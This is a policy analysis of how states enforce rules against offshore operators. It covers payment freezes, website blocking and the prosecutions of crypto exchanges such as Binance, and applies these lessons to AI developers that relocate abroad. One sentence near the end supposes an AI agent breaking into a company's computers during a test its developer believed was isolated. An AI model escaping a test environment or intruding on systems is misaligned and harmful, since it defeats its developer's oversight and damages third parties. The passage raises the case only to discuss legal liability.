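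In November 2026 the Gambling Commission announced that it would target illegal operators' money, assets and business models as well as their websites (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Widens Illegal Market Fight to Payments*). It had referred more than £40 million in suspected criminal funds for freezing since January, according to *Gambling Commission Targets Illegal Operators' Funds* (2026). The government has given it £26 million over three years to combat illegal gambling.

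Freezing goes further than the American payment rule. Under the current text of that rule, the eCFR's *Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling (Regulation GG)* (2008), a bank "blocks" a payment just by rejecting it and need not freeze the account. A site can ask the customer to try another method if one payment is rejected, but it may be unable to pay winnings or suppliers if its balance is frozen.

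The British figure is a count of referrals, and it is too early to know how much money courts will freeze or whether illegal sites will lose customers. British courts can most easily freeze accounts in Britain, where a careful offshore firm keeps little money, and they need reason to suspect that the money comes from crime. Running an unlicensed gambling site is a crime in Britain, but selling access to an AI model without the regulator's approval generally isn't. To use this method on AI developers, a government would have to create an offence first or rely on sanctions law.

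### The payments an AI developer depends on

A relocated AI developer receives money from customers and investors and pays it to cloud companies, chip suppliers and staff. Different governments can interrupt each flow, and only some flows matter for models the developer never sells.

| Payment | Who could stop it, and how | Main weakness | What it would affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From business customers** | The customer country, by banning purchases or through sanctions | Customers may buy the model through another company | Sales |
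| **From individual subscribers** | The customer country, by ordering card networks and app stores to refuse the developer | Payments are small and numerous, and some go through wallets or crypto | Sales |
| **To cloud companies** | The cloud company's home country, through sanctions or export rules | The developer may own its data centres or find another supplier | Training, internal deployment and sales |
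| **To chip suppliers** | The United States and a few allies, through export licences or sanctions | The developer keeps the chips it already has | Mainly training |
| **From investors and lenders** | The investors' home countries, through investment rules or sanctions | Other investors may step in, and the developer keeps money it has already raised | Training and internal deployment |
| **To staff** | The host country, or the United States by barring its citizens from working for the company | Local banks can pay everyone else | Training, slowly |

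The United States has the widest powers. Its president can use emergency economic powers, within the limits discussed earlier, to freeze a foreign company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. Banks settle most large dollar payments through New York, so these sanctions can also affect deals between two foreign companies. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay nearly $9 billion for moving dollars on behalf of clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, which were under American sanctions. Few banks would risk a similar penalty to handle payments for a sanctioned AI developer.

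The United States has also stopped a foreign software company from selling there. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the country, under rules on technology from "foreign adversaries". Kaspersky began to close its American business the next month. The rules cover only a handful of countries, so they would not apply to an American developer that had moved to France or the United Arab Emirates.

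Restrictions on investment have the same limit. Since January 2025 a Treasury Department programme has barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and has required them to report investments in companies developing somewhat smaller models. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 and extended it to several other adversaries. A government could use a similar rule to cut off funds for training a model abroad, long before the model had any customers.

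But relocation can weaken a rule that lists countries. In 2025 the Treasury reportedly questioned Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, about its investment in Manus, a start-up that then moved its headquarters from China to Singapore. A rule could avoid this problem by targeting conduct instead, for example by barring investment in any developer above a certain size that refuses safety inspections, wherever it is based.

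The EU has less power over finance than over sales. The Commission can order a model off the market under the AI Act, but the Act places no duties on banks or card networks. The EU could impose sanctions on a developer, but all 27 governments would have to agree, and they have normally used sanctions for matters such as war, terrorism and cyberattacks.

The imbalance matters most if the permissive host is the United States. The US government could seriously damage a developer that moved to Europe. European governments could stop their own residents from paying an American developer and their own funds from investing in it, but the developer's banks, chip suppliers and most of its investors would be outside their control.

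### Why large payments are easier to stop

Suppose a foreign developer earns $1 billion a year in a country, about as much as online poker earned in the United States in 2010. That revenue could come from 200 companies paying $5 million a year each, or from more than four million people paying $20 a month.

A payment of several million dollars leaves a contract, an invoice and a record in the buyer's accounts. An auditor may ask about it, and a bank can afford to check who will receive it. The buyer's managers also have far more to lose than a poker player, whom the 2006 law did not punish. A regulator could write to all 200 companies in a week.

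Payments from four million subscribers are more like gambling deposits. A card network can refuse them if it can identify the merchant, which should be easier than in gambling because there are only a few frontier developers and they are well known. The British practice of giving payment companies a list therefore suits AI better than the American system of codes, which would also block payments to thousands of harmless software firms. But a subscriber who pays with a wallet or crypto would be as hard to stop as a gambler who does the same.

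Resellers make both kinds of payment harder to block. Many businesses use an AI model through a cloud platform or another company's software, so they pay the reseller, which later pays the developer its share. A ban would need to cover the reseller's payment to the developer. That payment is large and regular, so it is a better target than the many smaller payments that fund it.

The developer's own spending is the easiest to see. The developer buys chips and cloud services in deals worth billions, from a few suppliers that want to keep trading with the rest of the world. Offshore poker companies had no comparable expense. They needed software, staff and a bank willing to handle deposits, and they could replace one weak bank with another.

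Stopping payments suddenly can harm customers who have done nothing wrong. Full Tilt's players waited years for their deposits, and a hospital or software company that relies on an AI model could lose an important service overnight. A ban on payments to an AI developer should set a closing date, allow refunds of prepaid fees and let customers keep paying for a short period while they switch. When the United States banned Kaspersky's software, for example, existing customers could still receive updates for about 100 days.

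### Developers that need no outside money

A developer backed by a rich government could survive a payment ban. The state can pay for data centres from its budget, hire the staff and use the model in its own ministries, so the developer doesn't need foreign customers or investors. It would still depend on equipment that the state cannot make, especially advanced chips.

A very profitable developer may gain some of the same independence. It can save enough to pay for its next model, or earn money by using its models internally, for example to design products it sells under another name. Financial restrictions would then take years to affect its training. A regulator should therefore find out how much cash a developer holds, and in which countries, before threatening to cut off its funding.

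People can download open-weight models without paying and run them on their own computers or rented ones. Those who rent pay a cloud company that may not know which model they are running. A payment ban would cut off the developer's income from support and hosting, but anyone with a copy could keep using the model.

Training an open-weight model is still expensive, and somebody has to pay for it before the release. Until then, a government can restrict investment, cloud contracts and chip purchases. After the developer publishes the weights, cutting off its money can only make the next model harder to build.

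## Blocking access to foreign services

A payment ban does little against a service that people use for free or pay for in crypto, so governments also try to block residents' access to the service itself. This has worked best against companies that wanted to do business openly in the country, such as Binance in India and OpenAI in Italy. Many illegal betting sites, however, moved to new web addresses and kept operating. Blocking does very little against an AI model once its weights are public.

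### How a block works

Governments mostly rely on private companies to carry out blocks.

| Who acts | What the user notices | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Internet provider** | The site does not open, or a warning page appears | The site can move to a new address |
| **App store** | The app is no longer available to download | People who already have the app can often keep using it |
| **Search engine** | The site disappears from search results | Anyone who knows the address can still visit |
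| **Company that registers or hosts the site's address** | The site stops working at that address, for visitors from every country | Many of these companies are abroad, and the site can register another address |
| **The service itself (geo-blocking)** | The service turns away visitors who appear to be in the country | The service has to cooperate |

Internet providers can block a foreign service in three main ways. The cheapest is to interfere with the domain name system, the directory that turns a web address into the numerical address of a server. A provider can also refuse all traffic to the numerical address, but many websites may share it, so this can block harmless sites too. The most precise method blocks only particular web addresses, but it requires the provider to inspect its customers' traffic, which is expensive, raises privacy problems and is difficult when the connection is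 encrypted.

Users can get around most of these blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be somewhere else. According to a minister's answer of March 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2026), an unlicensed gambling operator is not breaking British law if it can show that it blocks British customers, even though some people use VPNs to get past such blocks.

### Blocking too little and too much

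About 60% of countries in the European Economic Area block gambling websites, but there is little evidence on how well this works. The 2023 review mentioned earlier found only 14 relevant publications, and just two tested whether the blocks worked technically.

One of the two studies tested internet providers in Greece. The providers blocked between 22% and 100% of the addresses on the government's list, so a gambler's access depended on which provider they used. Officials updated the list by hand and sent it out as a PDF. It contained duplicates, expired addresses and three sites unrelated to gambling. The other study looked at Cyprus, where the list grew from 95 entries in 2013 to 2,563 in 2017.

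Neither study measured whether people gambled less. The review cites evidence from copyright law, where British blocks on piracy sites appear to have reduced illegal copying, partly because many users lack the skill to get around them. But heavy gamblers are likely to make the effort to get around a block, according to the review. A block on an AI service would probably also stop casual users more often than someone planning an attack.

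Opponents of blocking also worry about censorship and about who has the authority to order it. Quebec passed a law in 2016 that required internet providers to block unlicensed gambling sites, and a court struck it down as unconstitutional two years later. South Africa's internet providers' association objects to a proposal that would let the state block foreign gambling sites without a clear legal framework (Mawson, 2026, *ISP blocking sought as gambling Bill remains stalled*).

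Britain has now given the decision to judges, at least for suspending web addresses. *UK Crime and Policing Act*, a guide from Nominet, the company that runs the .uk domain, sets out the conditions. The judge must find that someone is using the address for serious crime, which can include unlicensed gambling, and that a suspension is necessary and proportionate. The applicant must also show that only an order would work, or that acting without one would seriously harm the effort to stop the crime. An order lasts up to 12 months, and a judge can extend it.

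These orders can apply to companies abroad. The Home Office's *HO IA 1010 Measures Impacting on Business* says that most of the companies that manage web addresses are outside Britain and want a formal request, such as a court order, before they act. It is too early to know whether foreign companies will obey the orders, because Gambling Commission officers could apply for them only from 30 November 2026 (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Domain and IP Suspension Powers Take Effect*).

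### What Australia and Britain achieved

Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, investigates a gambling site and then asks internet providers to block it under the Telecommunications Act 1997 (Winston 2026, *The ACMA blocks 8 new illegal online gambling websites*). It made its first request in November 2019. By May 2022, providers had blocked 481 sites, and more than 160 services had left the Australian market since ACMA began enforcing new rules in 2017 (ACMA 2022). By March 2026, 1,564 sites had been blocked and over 225 services had left (ACMA 2026, *Latest illegal online gambling websites blocked*).

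Between those dates, ACMA added 1,083 blocked sites, but only about 65 more services left. The firms willing to leave had probably done so early. Blask, which sells gambling-market data, estimates that offshore sites' share of Australian demand peaked at 69% in April 2025 and then fell sharply. If that is right, the share peaked more than five years after blocking began, so the blocks alone are unlikely to explain the fall. From 1 January 2027, Australian banks must also block payments to illegal sites (Tupikova (2026), in *ACMA Guides Banks on Blocking Illegal Gambling Payments*).

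Britain publishes more detail. The table uses figures from the Gambling Commission's *Activity to tackle unlicensed gambling and outcomes*.

| | April–June 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Web addresses (URLs) reported to search engines** | 32,608 | 147,721 | 7,677,211 |
| **Websites reported to search engines** | 321 | 366 | 1,835 |
| **Notices sent to illegal operators** | 145 | 217 | 546 |
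| **Websites that operators geo-blocked** | 108 | 27 | 25 |
| **Websites that registrars or hosts took down** | 22 | 14 | 7 |

In the six months to September 2026, the Gambling Commission reported 7.8 million URLs, and search engines removed 3.0 million of them. The Commission also sent 1,005 notices, 763 to operators and the rest to advertisers and affiliates (sites that earn money by sending gamblers to casinos). It says a notice gives an operator 48 hours to block British customers.

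The number of URLs is a poor measure of what the Commission achieved, because every page of a website has its own URL. The Commission reported about 4,200 URLs per website between July and September, up from about 400 in the previous quarter. The number of URLs rose 52-fold while the number of websites rose fivefold.

Sending operators more notices has not yet produced more compliance. The Commission sent them nearly four times as many between July and September 2026 as in the spring of 2025, yet fewer than a quarter as many websites geo-blocked British visitors. Some operators may respond in a later quarter, and the Commission may now be writing to more stubborn ones. Halvorsen (2026), in *UKGC*, reports that the Commission's acting chief executive said 1,668 sites had been "taken down or geo-blocked" in those six months. Operators, registrars and hosts together account for only 73 of these,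 so most must be sites that search engines stopped listing but that still work.

Operators also replace the sites they lose. The Gambling Commission notes that the most popular illegal sites today are different from those of a few months ago. The number of enforcement actions can therefore rise every year, because the regulator has more staff or because there are more illegal sites, without any change in the number of customers.

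The International Federation of Horseracing Authorities found that British visits to 227 unlicensed betting sites rose from 1.8 million a month in 2022 to more than 25 million in 2025 (Evans (2026), in *Illegal betting website traffic surges 19-fold in Britain since 2021*). But the Commission's data chief found no sustained growth in the time people spent on illegal sites over the 21 months to February 2026 (Livesley (2026), in *Illegal gambling*).

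Both could be right, since most of the growth may have come before the Commission's data begin. The racing study would also exaggerate the growth if it picked sites that are popular now, because it would miss older ones that have closed. The racing industry depends on income from licensed bookmakers, so it has an interest in the result. However, neither estimate shows visits falling as enforcement grew.

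The Gambling Commission's case studies are more informative than its totals. Its *Illegal online gambling* describes casinos that took in-game currency from users of a platform popular with children. The casinos ignored the Commission's notices but stopped working after registrars suspended their web addresses. Another site offered gambling with a game's currency. Its operator chose to geo-block British visitors, and the block was still in place when the Commission wrote up the case.

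### How India brought crypto exchanges back

India first drove many of its crypto traders to foreign trading platforms with taxes. From April 2022, it taxed crypto gains at 30% and did not let traders deduct their losses. Someone who made ₹100,000 on one token and lost ₹100,000 on another owed ₹30,000 despite having made nothing overall. From July, it also required 1% of the value of most sales to be withheld as an advance on income tax. A trader who sold and reinvested the same money 50 times would have about 40% of it withheld, and could reclaim any excess only after filing a tax return.

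Indian exchanges withheld the 1% tax, and foreign ones generally did not. The Esya Centre, a think tank in New Delhi, estimated that Indian exchanges lost 81% of their trading volume within about four months of the July change, and that 1.7 million users had switched to foreign exchanges. In a later study, it raised its estimate of users who had switched to between three and five million and estimated that Indians had traded ₹3.5 trillion (about $42 billion) offshore in the year to July 2023. The shift was plainly large, but the figures are uncertain. Offshore exchanges did not report to the Indian authorities, crypto prices crashed in 2022, and Esya was campaigning for a much lower tax.

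In March 2023 India extended its money-laundering law to crypto companies. The rule applied at the point of consumption, so any exchange that served Indians had to register with the Financial Intelligence Unit, check its customers' identities and report suspicious transactions, even if it had no office in the country. The big foreign exchanges ignored these requirements.

On 28 December 2023 the unit sent notices to nine of them, including Binance, KuCoin and Kraken, and asked the technology ministry to block their websites. By mid-January Apple and Google had removed the apps from their Indian stores, and internet providers had begun to block the sites.

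KuCoin registered in March 2024 and paid a penalty of about $41,000. Binance paid about $2.25 million in June and announced its registration in August. OKX, whose app had also disappeared, told its Indian customers to withdraw their money and left. Bybit, which was not one of the nine, suspended its Indian service in January 2025, paid about $1 million, registered and reopened the next month.

India gained some supervision of the largest exchanges, but the blocks did not end offshore trading. Esya estimated that Indians traded another ₹2.6 trillion on offshore exchanges between December 2023 and October 2024. That was only slightly less per month than before, although crypto prices had risen and some of the exchanges registered during that time. In October 2025 the unit sent notices to 25 more foreign exchanges. Registration covered only money laundering and did not protect customers if an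 exchange lost their deposits, as FTX had.

### Why exchanges registered when many betting sites did not

The terms of registration probably made the most difference. Binance could keep selling almost the same product in India if it ran identity checks, which it already did elsewhere, and paid a penalty that was tiny for a company of its size. An online casino often has no such option. It cannot get a licence in a country with a state monopoly, and a British licence would require it to turn away people who have barred themselves from online gambling through GamStop. One unlicensed operator received about 17% of its visits over six months in 2024 from an affiliate site that promoted casinos to these people, according to the Racing Post's *Explosion in black market gambling as unregulated betting site traffic surges*.

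Crypto exchanges also depend more on their names than online casinos do. Customers leave savings with an exchange for months and would be suspicious of a copy at an unfamiliar web address. Many customers trade through an app, and Apple and Google control nearly all app downloads outside China. A casino that takes small deposits through a website can easily change its name and address.

Binance had another reason to cooperate. A month before the Indian notices, it had pleaded guilty to crimes in the United States and accepted outside monitors, so a dispute with another government would have been risky. India's blocks may therefore have worked partly because of the American prosecution.

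The difference between the two industries has exceptions. In Norway, 71 gambling sites changed their service to leave the market before the regulator acted, and providers blocked 238 others, according to *Global approaches to tackling illegal gambling*, an article from IAGR, an association of gambling regulators. Some of those 71 may have had licences elsewhere to protect. Before ordering a block, a regulator should ask whether the company has a reputation to lose and whether it could afford to comply.

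### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Frontier developers resemble Binance more than they resemble an anonymous casino, and Italy has tested how two of them respond to an order.

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data and did not check users' ages. There had also been a data leak ten days earlier. OpenAI itself blocked access from Italy and refunded its subscribers there. In April the authority listed the changes it required, and ChatGPT returned on the 28th, after OpenAI had added clearer information about its use of data, a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training, and an age question for Italian users.

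The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied what happened in between by comparing more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italian interest in tools for getting around blocks rose at the same time, which may explain part of the recovery. So the order worked on the company even though many users could probably avoid it.

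In January 2025 the same authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, but many people could still open its website.

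DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea. It suspended new downloads there in February 2025 at the privacy regulator's request, changed its privacy policy and brought the app back in April. Italy's competition authority closed a separate investigation in early 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings that its answers could be wrong. A company that first refuses a regulator may therefore cooperate later. But these changes all concerned privacy notices, user choices and warnings, and were easy to make. Neither country tried to make a developer change how it tested a dangerous model, and a company might resist such a demand much more strongly.

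### Models that anyone can download

ChatGPT is a hosted service, meaning the model runs on computers the developer controls and users send it requests over the internet, so blocking the connection cuts off users' access to the model. The developer can also refuse a country's users, add safeguards for them or withdraw the model later.

DeepSeek had already given up that control by publishing the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, ten days before Italy's order. By the end of the month, Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 through their own cloud services. The order covered data that went to DeepSeek, but a person who runs R1 on their own computer sends the company no data. That largely solves the problem for a privacy regulator, but it makes matters worse for a regulator worried about help with cyberattacks or weapons, because nobody else sees the requests and the user can remove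 the model's safeguards.

After a developer publishes a model, a government can still ask the large download sites to remove the files, tell cloud companies to stop offering the model, or forbid its own agencies and contractors to use it. These steps would reduce ordinary business use, but they would not recover existing copies, and people could keep sharing the model from a single copy in another country.

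The substitutes are now good enough for this to matter. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. In November the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that Airbnb and DoorDash were among these companies, and warned that removing the models later would take years. They proposed keeping such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, a much narrower measure than a general block.

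Good substitutes also make a threat to block a hosted service easier to believe. If residents can switch to a model that is only three months behind, a block harms the country less than Italy's did in 2023, when ChatGPT had few rivals, and it may harm the developer more, because some customers will not come back. But if the government carries out the threat, people may move from a developer that tests its models and can still fix them to an open-weight model that no one can withdraw.

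## Prosecuting firms that have moved abroad

Blocking an offshore firm's website keeps some customers away, but the firm's managers can continue doing business in other countries. Criminal charges put the managers' own money and freedom at risk. Between 2023 and 2025, four large crypto exchanges with legal seats in the Seychelles or the Cayman Islands pleaded guilty in American courts, with penalties totaling more than $5 billion. The pleas came six to ten years after the companies began serving Americans. President Trump later pardoned one of the companies and five executives.

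### Making a law apply and enforcing it

To prosecute a foreign firm, a state needs the power to make its law cover what the firm does and the power to enforce that law by arresting people, searching offices or seizing money. International law gives states a lot of freedom over what their laws cover, but a state may enforce its law on another country's territory only if that country agrees. For example, the United States can make it a crime to run an unregistered exchange for Americans from Dubai, but its police can't arrest anyone there without the UAE's consent.

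A state usually relies on one or more of four grounds to apply its law to a foreign firm:

- **Effects at home:** The firm acts abroad but causes serious harm in the country. American courts have used this ground against foreign cartels since the 1940s.
- **Customers at home:** The firm sells to people in the country. Point-of-consumption rules rest on this ground.
- **Use of its banks:** The firm's money passes through the country's financial system, even if the buyer and seller are both abroad.
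- **Nationality of staff:** A state can regulate its own citizens wherever they work.

American courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the United States unless Congress has clearly said otherwise. A law meant for offshore firms should therefore state that it covers them.

A country's law can apply to people abroad whom its prosecutors cannot imprison, as an early betting case shows. In 1998 prosecutors in New York charged Jay Cohen, an American who ran a betting company called World Sports Exchange from Antigua. Cohen flew home to fight the charges, lost and received a 21-month prison sentence. Two partners, to whom American law applied equally, stayed in Antigua, where prosecutors could not imprison them, and the company kept taking bets for years.

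A government can ask the host country to extradite a suspect. Most extradition treaties require the conduct to be a serious crime in both countries, and many countries do not hand over their own citizens.

### BitMEX, Binance and KuCoin

| | BitMEX | Binance | KuCoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal seat** | Seychelles | Cayman Islands, with no declared headquarters | Seychelles |
| **Main ties to the US** | Customers, offices and a bank | Customers, especially large traders | About 1.5 million registered users |
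| **Offence** | No adequate programme against money laundering | The same, plus operating without registration and breaking sanctions | Operating without registration |
| **Founded or launched** | 2014 | 2017 | 2017 |
| **Company's guilty plea** | July 2024 | November 2023 | January 2025 |
| **Criminal penalty** | $100 million | $4.3 billion | $297 million |

BitMEX had the closest ties to the United States. It ran offices there and asked customers for only an email address. Its executives knew that Americans were still trading in 2018 despite a policy against it, and the company lied to a bank about what a subsidiary did, according to the Justice Department's *Global Cryptocurrency Exchange BitMEX Fined $100 Million For Violating Bank Secrecy Act*. Prosecutors charged the three founders and another executive in October 2020. Authorities arrested one founder in Massachusetts, and the other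 two later surrendered. All four pleaded guilty and received probation.

BitMEX's founders also agreed to pay $10 million each, and the company had already accepted a $100 million civil penalty in 2021, according to Baker McKenzie's *BitMEX Fined Additional $100 Million for Flouting U.S. Anti-Money Laundering Laws* (2025). The criminal case against the company lasted until January 2025. BitMEX complained in *Our Statement On Recent News* that prosecutors had first asked for more than $200 million and later for about $420 million.

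In 2019, Binance said it would block Americans and opened a separate exchange for them. But it worked to keep its biggest American traders on the main exchange, and its staff encouraged them to pose as foreign customers. The Justice Department's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution* puts its profit from American users at more than $1.6 billion between August 2017 and October 2022. Binance never filed a suspicious transaction report in those years. Because it matched buyers and sellers without separating them by country, it also caused $898 million in trades between Americans and people in Iran, which broke American sanctions.

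Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. He nevertheless flew to Seattle to plead guilty, resigned as chief executive and later served four months in prison. Binance probably settled because it wanted to keep its banks and business partners and to obtain licences in other countries. Few banks, partners or regulators would have wanted to deal with an exchange whose founder was a fugitive.

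KuCoin earned at least $184.5 million in fees from Americans. It agreed to give up that sum, pay a fine of about $113 million and leave the American market for at least two years, according to the Justice Department's *Kucoin Pleads Guilty To Unlicensed Money Transmission Charge*. Two founders had to give up their roles in the company and forfeit about $2.7 million each, and prosecutors agreed to defer the charges against them. KuCoin told customers elsewhere that its business in other markets was unaffected, Rubenfeld (2025) reported in *KuCoin pleads guilty in US to operating unlicensed money transmitting business*.

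KuCoin began requiring identity checks in August 2023, seven months before the indictment and five months after New York's attorney general sued it. The threat of enforcement may have changed its behaviour well before the guilty plea. A fourth exchange, OKX, pleaded guilty to the same offence in February 2025 and agreed to pay more than $500 million, according to the Justice Department's *OKX Pleads Guilty To Violating U.S. Anti-Money Laundering Laws*.

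These companies pleaded guilty to lacking controls or a registration, and Binance also pleaded guilty to sanctions violations. Prosecutors did not have to prove that any of them had laundered money. A missing registration is easy to prove, and prosecutors can charge a company for it before they find a victim.

### Binance after the plea

Binance lost its founder as chief executive, but by its own count its registered users grew from about 150 million at the time of the plea to 300 million two years later. It hired more compliance staff and accepted two outside monitors, one reporting to the Justice Department for three years and the other to the Treasury's financial crime unit for five. The monitors did not start until May 2024, six months after the plea.

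Evidence conflicts on how well the new controls work. More than $1 billion allegedly moved through Binance to wallets linked to Iran between March 2024 and August 2025, according to Unchained's *Treasury Privately Demands Binance Comply With 2023 Monitoring Program*, which cites internal company records first reported by Fortune. Most of that period was after the monitors started. Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said the company had found no sanctions violations, and Binance denied reports that it had fired investigators for raising the matter.

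In September 2026 prosecutors sued to seize $61 million that they linked to sales of Iranian oil through accounts at Binance. *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Binance's own review traced about $126 million through several other wallets to wallets linked to Iran. Binance says that none of its accounts traded directly with an entity in Iran. The totals differ partly because the investigators traced the money to different depths.

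The Justice Department is investigating whether Binance broke sanctions again. In October the head of its criminal division confirmed that the department was also reviewing whether the company had complied with its 2023 settlement, according to FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Prosecutors have not charged anyone, and the review may end without a case.

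The monitors' findings are secret, so these reports do not show that the monitors failed. In April 2026 Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked the Justice Department for the monitor's reports and asked whether Binance had obstructed the monitor's work. He also asked whether officials had discussed ending the monitorship early, as PYMNTS's *Binance and Justice Department in Talks to End Oversight Requirement* had reported the previous September. When prosecutors opened their new investigation, the monitorship was still due to run until May 2027. A government that puts a monitor inside an AI developer should require a public summary of the findings, because outsiders otherwise can't tell whether the arrangement works.

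Binance also benefited from its relationship with the American authorities. After North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion from it in October 2026, US prosecutors moved to recover $1.1 billion of the money, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). A company that depends on a government for such help has another reason to cooperate with it.

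### The pardons and the new policy

President Trump pardoned BitMEX's three founders, the fourth executive and the company itself on 27 March 2025, ten weeks after a judge had fined the company $100 million. He pardoned Zhao on 21 October, according to the Justice Department's *Clemency Grants by President Donald J. Trump (2025-Present)*. *Trump's Clemency Gap* (Pressley, 2025), a report by a Democratic member of Congress, calls the BitMEX pardon the first granted to a corporation.

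The White House said the Biden administration had prosecuted Zhao as part of a "war on cryptocurrency". Critics pointed to a conflict of interest, because Binance had helped a Trump family business launch a dollar-linked token that could earn the family tens of millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Law's *Binance Founder Zhao Wins Trump Pardon in Latest Clemency* (2025).

Binance itself did not receive a pardon. Ronald Lampard, a Justice Department official, told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the company had paid all the penalties it owed the department and still had to improve its controls. A pardon does not normally return money the government has already collected, and it cannot cancel a state's lawsuit.

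The department's enforcement policy also changed. Cohen, Wible and colleagues explain in *DOJ Announces Policy Ending “Regulation by Prosecution” of Digital Assets* that in April 2025 Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, issued a memo telling prosecutors to stop bringing cases that in effect imposed a regulatory system on digital assets. In the same memo, he told them not to charge regulatory violations except in special circumstances and disbanded the department's crypto enforcement unit. Fraud, terrorism and drug trafficking remained priorities.

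The law firm Pillsbury expected the practical effect to be limited, and some later events support that view. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, a developer of the crypto service Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The 2026 investigation of Binance also shows that sanctions cases continue. But a new exchange whose only offense is failing to register now has less reason to fear prosecution than KuCoin did.

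### Whether the penalties deter

A company that considers only money will break the law if its gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Binance made at least $1.6 billion from American users and paid $4.3 billion. On those figures, breaking the law was worthwhile if it had expected less than a 37% chance of paying:

1.6 ÷ 4.3 = 0.37

The same calculation for KuCoin, using its $184.5 million in fees and $297 million in penalties, gives 62%. The true figure is lower because KuCoin's profit was smaller than its fees. Both calculations leave out the deterrent effect of prison, legal costs and losing the American market. They also leave out a gain from the offence, since American traders attract foreign customers to an exchange.

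Delay weakens deterrence further. If a company can earn 10% a year on its money, a fine due in six years costs it 56% as much as the same fine paid today. A fast-growing company may find even a large fine easy to pay by then.

The longer a case takes, the more likely it is that the government will also change before it ends. Binance launched during Trump's first term and pleaded guilty under President Biden, and Trump pardoned its founder, Changpeng Zhao, in his second term. Managers of other offshore companies may hope for the same and spend money on lobbying instead of compliance. But Zhao had already served his sentence when he was pardoned, and BitMEX's founders had faced possible prison for years before Trump pardoned them, so prosecution remains a deterrent, though a weaker one than before.

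### How Antigua won and gained little

Small countries sometimes challenge a large country that prosecutes the firms they host. After Cohen's conviction, Antigua and Barbuda complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 that American laws shut its betting companies out of the US market. Online betting was one of the islands' main employers, and the government said the American campaign had eliminated thousands of jobs.

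Antigua relied on a promise the United States made in the 1990s to open "other recreational services" to foreign firms. The United States replied that it had never meant to include gambling. In April 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the promise covered gambling.

The Appellate Body accepted that a country may restrict online gambling to protect public morals. But the United States had not shown that it treated foreign and American firms equally, because a federal law on horse racing appeared to let American companies take bets remotely. The United States could have complied by barring its own companies from taking these bets or by letting foreign companies take them too. It did neither, and in 2007 a WTO panel found that it had not complied.

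Antigua then asked for permission to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year. The United States put the figure at $500,000. The arbitrators allowed $21 million, mostly because they assumed the United States would have opened only its market for betting on horse races to Antigua. They also let Antigua retaliate by suspending American copyrights, patents and trademarks, since tariffs on American goods would have hurt Antigua's own people more than the United States.

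The WTO gave its final authorisation in January 2013, almost ten years after the complaint. More than ten years later, Antigua had neither used it nor reached a settlement. Copying American films would have brought in little money and risked harming its relations with its most important neighbour. Meanwhile, the United States had announced that it would withdraw its promise on gambling and offered other trading partners better access to different service markets as compensation.

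Antigua's case suggests that a small host country can do little to protect an AI developer from a large customer country. A small host would have even less chance today. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a losing country can leave a case unresolved by appealing. A host such as the EU or China would be much stronger because it buys enough from other countries to make its retaliation painful.

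### What would tie a relocated AI developer to a prosecuting state

The four grounds would also apply to AI, but not equally well to models that a developer never sells.

| Ground | When it would apply | Use against internal models |
|---|---|---|
| **Customers** | The developer sells in the country, directly or through a reseller | Weak, unless the law places duties on the whole company |
| **Effects** | A model damages computers or injures people in the country | Strong, but usually only after the damage |
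| **Banks** | The developer pays for chips, data centres or staff through the country's banks | Useful while the developer depends on them |
| **Nationality** | Citizens of the country manage the developer or train its models | Strong against those people, wherever they work |

The United States has used nationality to restrict technical work abroad. In October 2022 it barred Americans from helping to develop or make advanced chips in China without a licence, and some Chinese companies lost American engineers within days. The rule worked without a trial because the engineers did not want to risk prosecution or lose the option of going home. But many senior AI researchers in the United States are citizens of other countries, so a similar rule would not cover all of a developer's staff.

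Prosecutors also need an offence they can charge before a disaster. Existing crimes cover only part of the danger. A developer that lies to investors about its safety tests may commit fraud, and one that sends controlled weights abroad without a licence may break export law. But computer-crime laws usually require intent or knowledge, which would be hard to prove if an AI agent broke into a company during a test that its developer believed was isolated.

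The exchange cases suggest a better approach. A legislature could make it a crime to knowingly train a model above a set size without registering it, to have no safety programme, or to hide a serious incident from the regulator. Prosecutors could prove a failure to register from the absence of a filing, just as they could show that Binance had never reported a suspicious transaction. A jury would find it much harder to judge whether a safety programme is good enough, so that decision is better left to a specialist regulator.

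This approach may punish a careful developer for missing paperwork and spare a reckless one that files every form. Blanche's memo criticised crypto cases on related grounds. A law could reduce the problem by reserving criminal charges for deliberate concealment or repeated refusal to register, and using civil penalties for other violations.

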